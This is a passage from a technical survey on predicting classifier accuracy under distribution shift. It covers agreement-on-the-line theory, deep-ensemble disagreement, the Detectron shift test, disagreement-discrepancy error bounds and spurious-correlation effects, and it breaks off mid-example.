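
### The best classifier plus a random direction

Trained classifiers can have suitable similarity scores because training starts from random weights. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter represent a partly trained classifier as

w = a·w* + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

where w* is the optimal classifier and ε is a random direction perpendicular to it. Early in training a is near 0, and it approaches 1 as the classifier improves. Real training does not follow so direct a path, but in their simulations logistic classifiers trained by gradient descent had much the same similarity scores as classifiers built from the formula. LeJeune and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training with a regularized loss leads to a similar form in high dimensions.

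If the data spread equally in all directions, the similarity of two such classifiers is

ρ = a₁a₂ + b₁b₂ (ε₁ · ε₂).

The last factor is close to zero in high dimensions because two random directions are nearly perpendicular. For d = 500, it typically differs from zero by about 0.045. This leaves a₁a₂, which equals x₁x₂/x*², where x* is the probit accuracy of the optimal classifier. In the paper's simulations, x* is 2, which corresponds to an accuracy of 97.7%. Two classifiers with 84% accuracy then have an expected ρ of 0.25, as in the middle row of the table. For d = 500, their actual ρ is between 0.16 and 0.34 with at least 95% probability.

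The task must also allow high accuracy. If the optimal classifier reached only 84%, two classifiers at 80% would both have to be close to it, and their ρ would be about 0.71. This fits the original experiments, where the benchmarks with matching lines had either a small shift, as with the satellite images, or a best model with at least 90% accuracy on familiar data.

When the shift is very large, as at m = 0.2, the acceptable range of ρ is so narrow that the classifiers fall outside it even when the data are spread equally in all directions.

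The match also fails if most of the variation in the data lies in a few directions. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix measure how much the data vary along each main direction. In one simulation, the k-th eigenvalue was proportional to 1/k². A common measure of effective dimension, the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, was then only about 2.5, despite the 500 directions. Random directions are far from perpendicular in so few dimensions, so ρ varied widely from pair to pair. The accuracy line was still exact, because it holds for every linear classifier, so it would be wrong to infer from the scattered agreement that accuracy was unpredictable.

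These results revise a claim in the 2022 paper. Baek and colleagues compared neural networks with other models, including logistic regression, nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests, on foggy CIFAR-10 images. Agreement was often linear for the other models too, but only neural networks had agreement and accuracy lines with the same slope and intercept, so the researchers concluded that the match was specific to neural networks. The Gaussian simulations show that linear classifiers can produce it as well. The theory also suggests why the earlier linear models did not. Logistic regression on raw pixels has a low accuracy ceiling, and neighboring pixels vary together, so the covariance probably decays fast. In the theory, whether the lines match depends on how the models' errors overlap, which is affected by the features and training as well as the type of model.

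### A test with CLIP features

To test whether the theory applies to real images, Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter trained linear classifiers on CLIP features of CIFAR-10 images and tested them on 19 kinds of corruption. Accuracy and agreement both followed strong linear trends for most corruptions, but the agreement trend was noticeably weaker for six. The table shows these six and, for comparison, three corruptions with almost no difference.

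| Corruption | R²: accuracy | R²: agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Shot noise | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Speckle noise | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Glass blur | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Impulse noise | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| JPEG compression | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Fog | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Contrast | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Motion blur | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Under the six corruptions with weaker agreement, the eigenvalues of the feature covariance decayed faster than under the others, as the theory predicts. The weakest agreement trends also occurred under the largest shifts, which fits the theory too but makes it hard to tell how much eigenvalue decay and shift size each contributed. But the prediction assumes that the shape of the covariance stays fixed, and the different decay rates show that the corruptions change it. Some of the scatter may come from changes in ρ between familiar and corrupted images.

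### The guarantee against false assurance

For a user without labels, the dangerous case is one where agreement follows a line and accuracy does not. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter present a theorem meant to rule this out. They take a pair's deviation from the accuracy line, measured in agreement, and split it into three parts:

- The scale part is the mismatch in the earlier table. It can arise even if every classifier's accuracy is exactly on the line.
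- The perturbation part comes from classifiers whose accuracy is off the line.
- The covariance part comes from changes in ρ when the shift alters Σ.

The theorem concerns only the perturbation part. Let δ be the distance from the line, in probit units, of the classifier that lies farthest from it, and let x be that classifier's probit accuracy on familiar data. Then at least one pair has a perturbation part of size

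[ 2Φ( m√(x*² − x²) ) − 1 ] · |δ|

or more. With m = 0.6, x* = 2 and x = 1, the factor in brackets is 0.70. If the worst classifier is 0.3 units below the line, some pair must have a perturbation part of at least 0.21. The proof pairs the worst classifier with the optimal one. If the optimal one is nearly perfect, a drop in accuracy has to appear in that pair's agreement.

This does not guarantee that scattered accuracy will be visible in an agreement plot. The scale and covariance parts, which the theorem does not limit, can cancel the perturbation part. The theorem also guarantees a deviation in only one pair, which might hardly change R² in a large collection.

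The assumptions are restrictive too, because the collection must include the optimal classifier and the worst classifier must lie below the line. The proof also fails if the worst classifier's accuracy on shifted inputs falls below 50%, which the theorem does not exclude. As that accuracy approaches zero, the classifier's agreement with the optimal classifier levels off at the optimal classifier's error rate, so the deviation in agreement stops growing while the deviation in accuracy continues to grow.

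Finally, the classifiers' errors point in random directions by construction, so the theorem barely applies to errors that all the models share. Reversing the signs of both x₁ and x₂ in the agreement formula leaves agreement unchanged. In the extreme case, if a shift swapped the labels of the two classes, every classifier with 90% accuracy would drop to 10%, but every agreement rate would stay the same. The theory excludes this case by requiring α to be positive, but a user can't check this requirement without labels.

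### Which randomness the models share

In an earlier theoretical paper, *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) reached a less favorable conclusion about whether the lines coincide. They analyzed random features models, which are two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer and a trained second layer. These models predict a number rather than a class, so the researchers measured error and disagreement as mean squared differences, without a probit. The shift changes the covariance of the inputs, and the models differ in width, the number of units in the first layer.

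The result depends on whether the two models share only their training data, only their first-layer weights, or neither. Lee and colleagues prove the following for networks with more units than training examples and no penalty on large weights, in the limit as the number of dimensions grows.

| Shared by the two models | Disagreement on a line? | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Same as for error | Can differ from that for error |
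| Training data | Yes | Same as for error | Zero, so it can differ from that for error |
| First-layer weights | No | – | – |

Adding a penalty on large weights makes the linear relation approximate. The relation does not hold when there are fewer units than training examples.

Retraining a network with a new seed is closest to the case of shared training data. In that case, predicting error from the disagreement line would give the right slope but could be off by the same amount for every model. This problem doesn't arise in the Gaussian theory because its two classes are balanced, which puts both intercepts at zero. Neither theory explains why the fitted lines for image networks have nearly equal, nonzero intercepts.

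Lee and colleagues also show that as the first layer becomes very wide, disagreement between models trained on the same data goes to zero. In this limit, the output depends only on the data and the training method, not on the random weights. The models can still be wrong, so disagreement can't be used to estimate the size of their error.

Their experiments also show that a clean line for disagreement does not by itself imply one for error. They trained random features models on 1,000 examples at a time, with widths from 3,000 to 49,000, using Camelyon17 and two-class versions of corrupted CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Disagreement between models with the same training data followed a line on all three datasets, but error showed no clear linear trend, especially on Tiny ImageNet and Camelyon17. The researchers attribute this to a change in the relation between inputs and labels, which affects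 error but cannot affect disagreement. These models are much simpler than the deep networks of the 2022 experiments, where accuracy and agreement were both scattered on Camelyon17.

### Why adapting the models restores the lines

Test-time adaptation, which adjusts networks using unlabeled shifted inputs, produced strong lines on several shifts that had none before. Kim and colleagues explain this with the rescaling condition. The last layer of a deep network is a linear classifier on the features computed by the earlier layers, so a shift that changes images in a complicated way could still produce a line if it only rescaled those features.

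They tested this on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. For each class, they used cosine similarity to compare the mean and covariance of the features on clean and noisy images. The similarity equals 1 if the clean and noisy statistics differ only in scale. They also estimated α and γ from the change in scale and compared α/γ with the slope of the fitted accuracy line. The two adaptation methods are TENT and one that only recomputes the means and variances that batch normalization layers use to standardize a network's internal values.

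| Networks | Similarity of means | Similarity of covariances | α/γ from features | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 0.69 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Batch normalization recomputed | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| TENT | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.753 | 0.778 |

After adaptation, the noise almost purely rescaled the features, and the amount of rescaling predicted the slope well. This also explains why the points can stay close to a line even when the networks still lose a lot of accuracy. Adaptation can remove the changes in direction and shape that scatter the points, while leaving a large change in scale that lowers them all in a regular way.

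But each network has its own features, so the rescaling condition alone would allow each its own slope. The networks lie near a common line only because their values of α/γ are similar. The standard deviation of α/γ across architectures was about 0.07. For a network with 95% accuracy on clean images, a difference of that size would change the predicted accuracy on noisy images by about two percentage points.

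A cosine similarity of 0.97 between covariance matrices is also incomplete evidence about shape, because directions with large variance dominate the cosine. In the earlier example with two features, added noise most affected the feature with the small spread, but the resulting change in that feature's variance would barely change the cosine.

Methods that align the features less well gave weaker trends. Kim and colleagues found that adaptation only partly restored the lines on the camera-trap pictures, where R² rose from 0.31 to 0.79 for accuracy and from 0.16 to 0.67 for agreement. On the noisy CIFAR-10 images, T3A, which adapts only the final classifier and leaves the features unchanged, gave an R² of 0.80 for accuracy but 0.46 for agreement. The rescaling condition applies only to accuracy, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether adaptation also gives pairs of networks the similarity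 scores that agreement requires.

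## Ensemble disagreement as a detector of unfamiliar inputs

An agreement rate describes a whole collection of inputs, but a hospital with a new scanner may also want to know which individual scans to send to an expert. It can run several networks on each scan and treat strong disagreement as a sign that the scan is unlike the training data. The reasoning is that training on the same labels makes networks give similar answers near the training examples, but their answers can differ elsewhere.

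### Deep ensembles and the two parts of their uncertainty

The standard method comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). An engineer trains several networks of the same design on the full training set, each with its own random starting weights and order of examples, and averages the probabilities they assign to each class. The paper recommends five networks. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, as is common with decision trees, made the results worse; such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. On ImageNet, averaging reduced the error rate from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten.

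The usual measure of uncertainty in a prediction p is its entropy,

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k.

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and 1 bit when two classes have half each. Let p_m be the prediction of network m, and p̄ the average over the M networks. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄).

Here KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k log₂(p_k/q_k) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when p and q are the same. The formula follows from writing each divergence as −H(p_m) − Σ_k p_{m,k} log₂ p̄_k. Averaging the last term over the networks gives H(p̄), because the average of p_{m,k} is p̄_k.

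The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual networks' predictions, and the second is the disagreement among them. This disagreement is the mutual information between the predicted label and the choice of network, or how much knowing which network made the prediction would reveal about the label.

Suppose two networks look at a cow on sand and at an animal too blurred to recognize.

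| Photograph | Network 1 | Network 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on sand | 95% cow | 5% cow | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Blurred animal | 50% cow | 50% cow | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is 50% "cow" for both photographs, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit for each. For the cow on sand, most of that uncertainty comes from disagreement between two confident networks, while for the blurred animal, all of it is present in each network's own prediction.

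Many researchers interpret the disagreement part as epistemic uncertainty, which more training data would reduce, and the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input. On this view, an engineer who can afford one more label should choose the cow on sand, because labeling the blurred photograph would do little to improve the networks.

### Letters, corrupted images and bacteria

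Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the method by training networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and showing them letters from NotMNIST. The networks could answer only with a digit, so every answer to a letter was wrong. The best possible response was to spread the probability evenly over the ten digits, which gives an entropy of 3.32 bits.

The ensemble's entropy stayed low on new digits but rose on letters as the researchers added networks. The average entropy of the individual networks does not systematically change with their number, so the rise must come from disagreement between them. The researchers also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which gets several predictions from one network by randomly switching off some of its units. Its predictions for some letters still had an entropy close to zero.

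The ensemble agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a handwritten 1. Disagreement therefore depends on how much an input resembles a training class, and an unfamiliar input can go unnoticed if it closely resembles one. Entropy also rose when the researchers trained networks on house numbers and tested them on CIFAR-10 objects, and when they trained on ImageNet dogs and tested on other ImageNet classes.

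Letters are very different from digits, so this is a fairly easy test. A harder test is whether an ensemble's confidence stays accurate as familiar images become more corrupted. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, applied 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. They measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages each group's gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 90% confident on a group of images and right on 70% of them, the gap is 20 points.

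The table gives the quartiles of this error, in percentage points, over all the corrupted versions of each test set. Temperature scaling corrects a single network's confidence with one number fitted on familiar data.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
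| Single network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Calibration got worse for every method as corruption increased, but least for the ensemble. At the lower quartile the methods were close, and dropout was slightly better than the ensemble. At the upper quartile on ImageNet, the ensemble's calibration error was about a third of the single network's. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks.

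The ensemble did not do better on every kind of data. Ovadia and colleagues also predicted clicks on online advertisements and simulated a shift by randomly replacing some input features. On this task, the ensemble's upper quartile was 14.1 points, compared with 13.5 for a single network and 11.6 for dropout.

In another test, networks learned to recognize ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, and the test data also included 60 classes they had never seen. The ensemble did best, but its accuracy was below 65% even on sequences where it was at least 90% confident. The networks evidently agreed with confidence on many sequences from unknown bacteria, so a laboratory could not rely on disagreement alone to find those sequences.

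### Does an ensemble detect more than one larger network would?

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many parameters as one, so its advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in a single network. At medium and high levels of corruption, the wider network was neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the original.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, reached a different conclusion by comparing ensembles with larger networks that perform equally well. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as

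U(p) = 1 − Σ_k p_k²

which splits in the same way as entropy. The uncertainty of the averaged prediction is the average uncertainty of the networks plus the variance of their probabilities, summed over classes. For the cow on sand above, 0.5 = 0.095 + 0.405. If every network puts all its probability on one label, the average uncertainty is zero and only the disagreement remains.

The researchers trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with five networks. As expected, disagreement, measured as the variance across the networks' predictions, was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones. They then compared familiar and shifted images on which the networks had the same average uncertainty. Disagreement was nearly the same on both, with differences that were at most a few percentage points or statistically insignificant. This suggests that disagreement is not a signal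 of unfamiliarity separate from average uncertainty.

On these data, the networks disagreed more on shifted images because each network was less certain about them. If an engineer already knows how uncertain a typical single network is about an image, measuring disagreement adds little information about whether the image is shifted. All the shifted images belonged to classes the networks had learned, so the experiment does not directly cover cases like letters shown to a digit classifier.

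Abe and colleagues also studied what the variance does measure. The Brier score of a prediction is the sum of squared differences between its probabilities and the correct answer, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. On any input,

average Brier score of the networks − Brier score of the ensemble = variance.

For the cow on sand, the two networks score 0.005 and 1.805, for an average of 0.905. The ensemble scores 0.5, which is 0.405 lower, and this difference equals the variance. The variance therefore measures how much averaging improves the score on that input, and one can calculate it without the true label.

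A larger network and an ensemble improved on a single network for much the same images. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one network of similar depth but four times the width. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. Their improvements over a single ResNet-18 on individual images had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as one would expect between two equally good ensembles. Disagreement within an ensemble thus partly indicates where a bigger network would give a better answer.

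Ensembles also stayed on the accuracy line. Abe and colleagues fitted separate lines to ensembles and single networks, and the coefficients differed by at most 1%, so an ensemble's OOD accuracy is about what its ID accuracy predicts. Combining four networks of different designs gave no effective robustness either.

The two groups' results are compatible. Ovadia and colleagues' wider network did not match their ensemble on corrupted images, so they could not tell whether an equally good single network would be as well calibrated. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy. They recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve performance, but they object to treating disagreement as a measure of missing data.

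### Why very wide models can agree without enough data

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, give a mathematical reason for this objection. They study random features models, the two-layer networks with a random first layer that Lee, Moniri and colleagues also analyzed. Each model has more features than training examples, so it can fit the training data exactly. The models share their training data and differ only in their random features.

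Under mild assumptions, the average of infinitely many such models makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. Write h(x) for the prediction of one model and h_∞(x) for that of the infinitely wide model. The variance between models is then

Var[h(x)] = E[ (h(x) − h_∞(x))² ].

Disagreement at x therefore measures how much the prediction would change if the model were wider. Very wide models agree closely even on inputs where they are wrong, as Lee and colleagues also found.

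In one special case, the variance does reflect missing data. If the random features follow a Gaussian distribution, then

Var[h(x)] = r(x)² · ‖h_∞‖² / (D − N − 1)

where D is the number of features, N is the number of training examples and ‖h_∞‖ measures the complexity of the infinitely wide model. The factor r(x)² is the uncertainty that a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method, would assign to x. It is zero at the training examples and generally grows away from them.

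Even here, only the pattern of variance across inputs reflects the data. With six training examples, increasing the number of features from 200 to 400 raises the variance's denominator from 193 to 393, which cuts the variance by about half without any new data. A warning threshold chosen for one number of features would therefore be wrong for another.

For more realistic features, the pattern itself can be misleading. Dern and colleagues compared the ensemble's variance with the Gaussian process's uncertainty for features made with the ReLU, a function common in neural networks that replaces negative values with zero. The two differed substantially over the range of inputs.

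Real networks also train their first layers, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. But in an experiment on California house prices with 12,000 training examples, neural network ensembles had about the same error as single larger networks with the same total number of parameters.

Ensembles have a clearer advantage when each member uses only a small part of the data for each prediction. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly (2026), in *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift*, study models related to random forests. Each member divides the input space into random cells and, for any input, predicts the average label of the training examples in the same cell. After a shift, the cell around a new input may contain hardly any training examples, but each member has a different cell around that input, and together these cells cover more of the data.

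In their theory, the random part of the ensemble's error depends on the average of 1/ν, where ν is the share of the training distribution that falls in the combined cells. If one cell covers 1% of the distribution and the combined cells of ten members cover 4%, 1/ν falls from 100 to 25. More severe shifts therefore require larger ensembles. The wide models of Dern and colleagues don't benefit comparably from ensembling, because each already fits every training example.

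The choice of members also matters for neural networks. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, examined ensembles built by training two networks and mixing their weights in different proportions to create more. This takes less compute than training every member separately. It works when all the mixtures have low loss, in which case the networks are said to lie in the same basin. Networks from one basin gave the same wrong label more often than networks from different basins. An engineer who relies on disagreement to find errors will therefore miss more of them with an ensemble built this way.

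### Training a model to disagree

An ordinary ensemble contains only the models that repeated training produces. One can instead search for a model that agrees with the deployed one on familiar data but disagrees with it on the new sample. This search shows more about what the training data allow than another random run would. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turned it into a statistical test called Detectron.

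Suppose a hospital has a deployed classifier f and ten unlabeled scans from a new scanner. Detectron works as follows:

1. Train a new classifier g of the same type as f to predict the correct labels of the original training data and to contradict f on the ten scans.
2. Set aside the scans on which g contradicts f, and train another classifier to contradict f on the rest. Repeat until there are five classifiers or no scans left.
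3. Record the share of the ten scans on which at least one classifier contradicted f.
4. Repeat the whole procedure 100 times with random samples of ten familiar scans that f has not seen in training. Report a shift if the share for the new scans is higher than in 95% of these repetitions.

The last step is necessary because a flexible network can memorize ten new scans and contradict f on them even if they come from the same source as the old ones. When the source is the same, the test gives a false alarm about 5% of the time.

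The loss for g adds two terms. The first is the usual loss on the labeled training data. The second is a disagreement loss on each new scan x,

−(1/(K − 1)) Σ_{k ≠ f(x)} log g_k(x)

where K is the number of classes and g_k(x) is the probability that g gives to class k. This loss is smallest when g gives no probability to the label chosen by f and spreads it evenly over the other classes. For n new scans, the disagreement loss has a weight of 1/(n + 1), or 1/11 for ten scans. Contradicting f on all ten scans then counts for less than getting one more training example right. Training also stops early if accuracy on held-out familiar data falls by more than 5%.

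Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on CIFAR-10.1, on Camelyon17 tissue patches from a new hospital, and on heart disease records from different countries. The table shows how often each method detected the shift in samples of 10, 20 and 50 inputs. Each method has two versions, one based on the rate of disagreement and one on the entropy of the averaged predictions.

| Method | CIFAR-10.1 (10 / 20 / 50) | Camelyon17 (10 / 20 / 50) | Heart disease (10 / 20 / 50) |
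|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23% / 40% / 74% | 10% / 11% / 13% | 2% / 0% / 32% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33% / 52% / 68% | 14% / 26% / 82% | 13% / 32% / 64% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% / 54% / 83% | 97% / 100% / 96% | 24% / 57% / 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% / 56% / 92% | 97% / 100% / 100% | 45% / 88% / 100% |

The difference is largest on Camelyon17. Ordinary disagreement detected the new hospital in only 13% of samples of 50 patches, not far above the false-alarm rate, while Detectron detected it in 97% of samples of ten patches. Repeated training produced networks that mostly agreed with each other on the new patches, although it was easy to find other networks that did well on the old hospitals and disagreed with them on the new one.

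On CIFAR-10.1, Detectron's advantage is within the margin of error with ten images and becomes clear only with 50. The heart disease comparison is less direct because Detectron used boosted decision trees there, while the ordinary ensemble used neural networks.

Detectron also gives some information about individual inputs. As the researchers removed CIFAR-10.1 images on which a new classifier contradicted f, f's accuracy on the remaining images rose, so the removed images tended to be ones that f got wrong.

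However, the test does not directly measure harm. Ginsberg and colleagues define a shift as harmful if at least two models do well on familiar data but are more likely to disagree with each other on the new data than on the old. A shift could meet this definition even if the deployed model is right on every new input, because the model that contradicts it could be wrong. All three test shifts lowered accuracy, so the detection rates do not show how often Detectron would flag a harmless shift.

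Detectron can also miss a harmful shift. A type of model that is too simple to express the true rule may also be too simple to express an alternative to f. Both false alarms and missed shifts can cause harm. Ginsberg and colleagues note that a hospital might withhold a useful model from patients because of an alarm, and they mainly recommend collecting more diverse training data.

### From disagreement to an error bound

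A test like Detectron says that something has changed, but not how many errors to expect. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a similar search to put an upper limit on the error rate. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers as the difference in how often they disagree on shifted and on familiar inputs:

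Δ(h, h′) = disagreement on D′ − disagreement on D.

Let y* be the true labeling rule. A classifier's error rate is its rate of disagreement with y*, so

error of h on D′ = error of h on D + Δ(h, y*).

This is true by definition, but nobody can compute the last term without labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y* with a critic, a classifier trained to agree with h on familiar inputs and disagree with it on shifted ones. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true rule:

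Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, critic).

The argument for this assumption is that the critic is chosen specifically to contradict h on the shifted data, whereas the true rule is not. If the assumption holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on D′ ≤ measured error on D + measured Δ(h, critic) + √[ (n + 4n′) · ln(1/δ) / (2nn′) ]

where n and n′ are the numbers of familiar and shifted inputs. The last term allows for chance in the samples.

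Suppose h has an error rate of 5% on 10,000 familiar images, and the critic disagrees with h on 2% of those images and 32% of 10,000 shifted ones. The discrepancy is 30 points. For δ = 0.01, the last term is 3.4 points, so h's error rate after the shift is at most about 38%.

In practice, the critic is a linear classifier on the deployed network's features or raw outputs. This restriction keeps the bound useful. If familiar and shifted images can be told apart, an unrestricted critic could agree with h on every familiar image and disagree on every shifted one, and the bound would be close to or above 100%.

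But with this restriction, the true rule may lie outside the set of possible critics, so the assumption can fail. Apart from the terms for chance, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, and a user without labels cannot verify either one. Like every label-free method, this one cannot detect a change that affects only the labels.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on many image benchmarks and found that the bound held almost every time, even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%. The few exceptions involved one type of learned representation. Three earlier methods for estimating accuracy without labels did well on average but usually overestimated it, and their errors grew as true accuracy fell. The bound is more cautious, which suits a hospital, where overestimating a model's accuracy could harm patients.

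### A flaw in the training losses

Both Detectron and the error bound depend on finding a model that disagrees as much as possible. Gradient-based training can't maximize a count of disagreements directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged, so researchers minimize a smooth loss instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the losses of both earlier papers are inconsistent when there are more than two classes. Minimizing them can fail to maximize the disagreement discrepancy, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic.

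The problem arises where familiar and shifted inputs overlap. Suppose there are ten classes, and in some region shifted inputs are twice as common as familiar ones. The critic should disagree with h there, because each disagreement gains twice as much on shifted inputs as it loses on familiar ones. But if the two terms of Detectron's loss have equal weight, the loss is smallest when the critic gives a probability of 1/3 to the label chosen by h and 2/27 to each of the other nine. That label is still the most probable, so the critic agrees with h.

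With ten classes, this happens when the ratio of familiar to shifted inputs is between 1/9 and 1. For Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, the range is narrower, from about 0.56 to 1. With two classes, both ranges disappear.

Marchant and colleagues propose the disagreement loss

−log(1 − q)

where q is the probability that the critic gives to the label chosen by h. This loss does not require the critic to spread the remaining probability evenly. In the example, the best value of q is still 1/3, but the critic may now put the other 2/3 on a single class, which then becomes its prediction.

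The researchers state that the new loss is consistent for any number of classes. This follows if a critic counts as disagreeing whenever q is below one half, but not if the critic's prediction is its most probable class. In that case, spreading the remaining probability evenly gives the same loss but leaves the label chosen by h as the most probable. The experimental results are therefore better evidence for the new loss than the general guarantee is.

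On 130 combinations of shift and model, the new loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. When the older loss finds a smaller discrepancy, the resulting bound on error is lower, so it looks more precise but may be false. The new loss's advantage grew when the researchers altered some of the shifted images to make the bound fail. When they altered half of the images, the new loss gave the largest discrepancy of the three losses in every case.

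The new loss also improved Detectron. The original heart disease test had two classes, and the old and new losses are equivalent with two classes, so Marchant and colleagues used the five severity levels in the original records. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the test gives a shifted sample a higher score than an unshifted one. The new loss raised this area from 0.821 to 0.908 with ten patients per sample, and from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20. With 50 patients, the area was close to 1 for both losses.

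The error bound still depends on its underlying assumption even with a better loss. When Marchant and colleagues set δ to a small value, the true error exceeded the bound more often than δ allows with both the old and new losses.

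## Errors that all the models share

Detectron and the error bound both use a model trained specifically to disagree, because ordinary training runs may all learn the same rule. If five networks classify cows and camels by the background, all five label a cow on sand "camel", and training more networks the same way will not expose the error. The theorem that links scattered accuracy to scattered agreement barely applies to such shared errors. A shared spurious feature can also make accuracy follow a curve or even a falling trend instead of the usual line, and agreement may lie well above it.

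### A curve instead of a line

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied subpopulation shifts, in which training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions. In their standard example, a majority group makes up 90% of the familiar data and a minority group 10%, while the shifted test set contains equal shares of both. If a model has accuracy A on the majority and B on the minority, then

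ID accuracy = 0.9A + 0.1B

OOD accuracy = 0.5A + 0.5B.

A model with 95% accuracy on the majority and 40% on the minority has an ID accuracy of 89.5% and an OOD accuracy of 67.5%. Another model with 93% and 60% has an ID accuracy of 89.7% and an OOD accuracy of 76.5%. Their ID accuracies are nearly equal because the minority makes up only a tenth of the ID data.

Under the same formulas, the two accuracies can move in opposite directions. Suppose a change in training raises A by one point and lowers B by d points. ID accuracy rises if d is less than 9, and OOD accuracy falls if d is more than 1. So for any d between 1 and 9, the change improves accuracy on familiar data but reduces it after the shift.

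The researchers trained 500 networks on each of six datasets, one for each combination of five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. Three datasets contain a spurious correlation. One of them has pictures of cats and dogs, grouped by whether they show the animal indoors or outdoors, and 88% of the cats are indoors while 88% of the dogs are outdoors. The other three datasets have a rare group but no link between group and label. One of these is 67% photographs and 33% cartoons of the same seven kinds of object.

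Minority accuracy followed a curve when plotted against majority accuracy, and the curve was much more pronounced on the three datasets with a spurious correlation. On those datasets, the curve had a turning point. On one side of it, networks with higher majority accuracy had lower minority accuracy, and on the other side both accuracies rose together. Rescaling to probit axes straightened the curves for the three datasets without a spurious correlation, in line with the earlier studies, but not for the other three.

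To test whether the spurious correlation causes the curvature, Liang and colleagues used a task that Rolf and colleagues (2021) created from CIFAR-10, in which networks decide whether the object in a picture moves by air or by land. Every training set had 5,000 images of each class, and 6,000 of the 10,000 images showed vehicles while the other 4,000 showed animals. Liang's team changed only how strongly being a vehicle predicted moving by air. The curve bent more as this link grew stronger. Since the test data and these totals stayed fixed, this is good evidence that the link bends the curve.

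The curve also appeared among networks trained from scratch and among networks trained with methods designed to resist spurious correlations, including invariant risk minimization. It is mathematically possible for a model to lie off the curve, since flipping a biased coin for each input to choose between two networks can produce any point on the straight line between them. Trained networks were far from such lines, so the curve's shape must come from the data and the training procedure.

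Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than the experiment. For two classes, they prove that the gap between a model's accuracies on the two groups is

gap = |q₁ − q₀| · |r₁ − r₀|

where q₁ and q₀ are the shares of one class in the majority and minority groups, and r₁ and r₀ are the model's accuracies on the two classes. If 75% of the vehicles and 12.5% of the animals move by air, and the model is right on 90% of the air images and 80% of the land images, the gap is 0.625 × 0.10, or about 6 points. The proof assumes that, among images with the same label, the image carries no information about its group. A model could not use the background at all under that assumption. The formula therefore describes the effect of different class proportions, not of a shortcut.

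### Agreement above accuracy

On the same six datasets, Liang and colleagues plotted agreement for 500 random pairs of networks next to the accuracy of the 500 networks. The agreement and accuracy curves almost coincided on the datasets without a spurious correlation. On the three datasets with a spurious correlation, agreement still followed a curve, but it lay above the accuracy curve, so an estimate based on agreement would be systematically too high. Liang and colleagues plot this gap but give no average error for the estimates.

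An example shows how large the error could be. Take two networks for a two-class task, each with 95% accuracy on the majority and 40% on the minority. Suppose they agree on 93% of majority images and, because both rely on the background, on 90% of minority images. With the 90/10 and 50/50 proportions,

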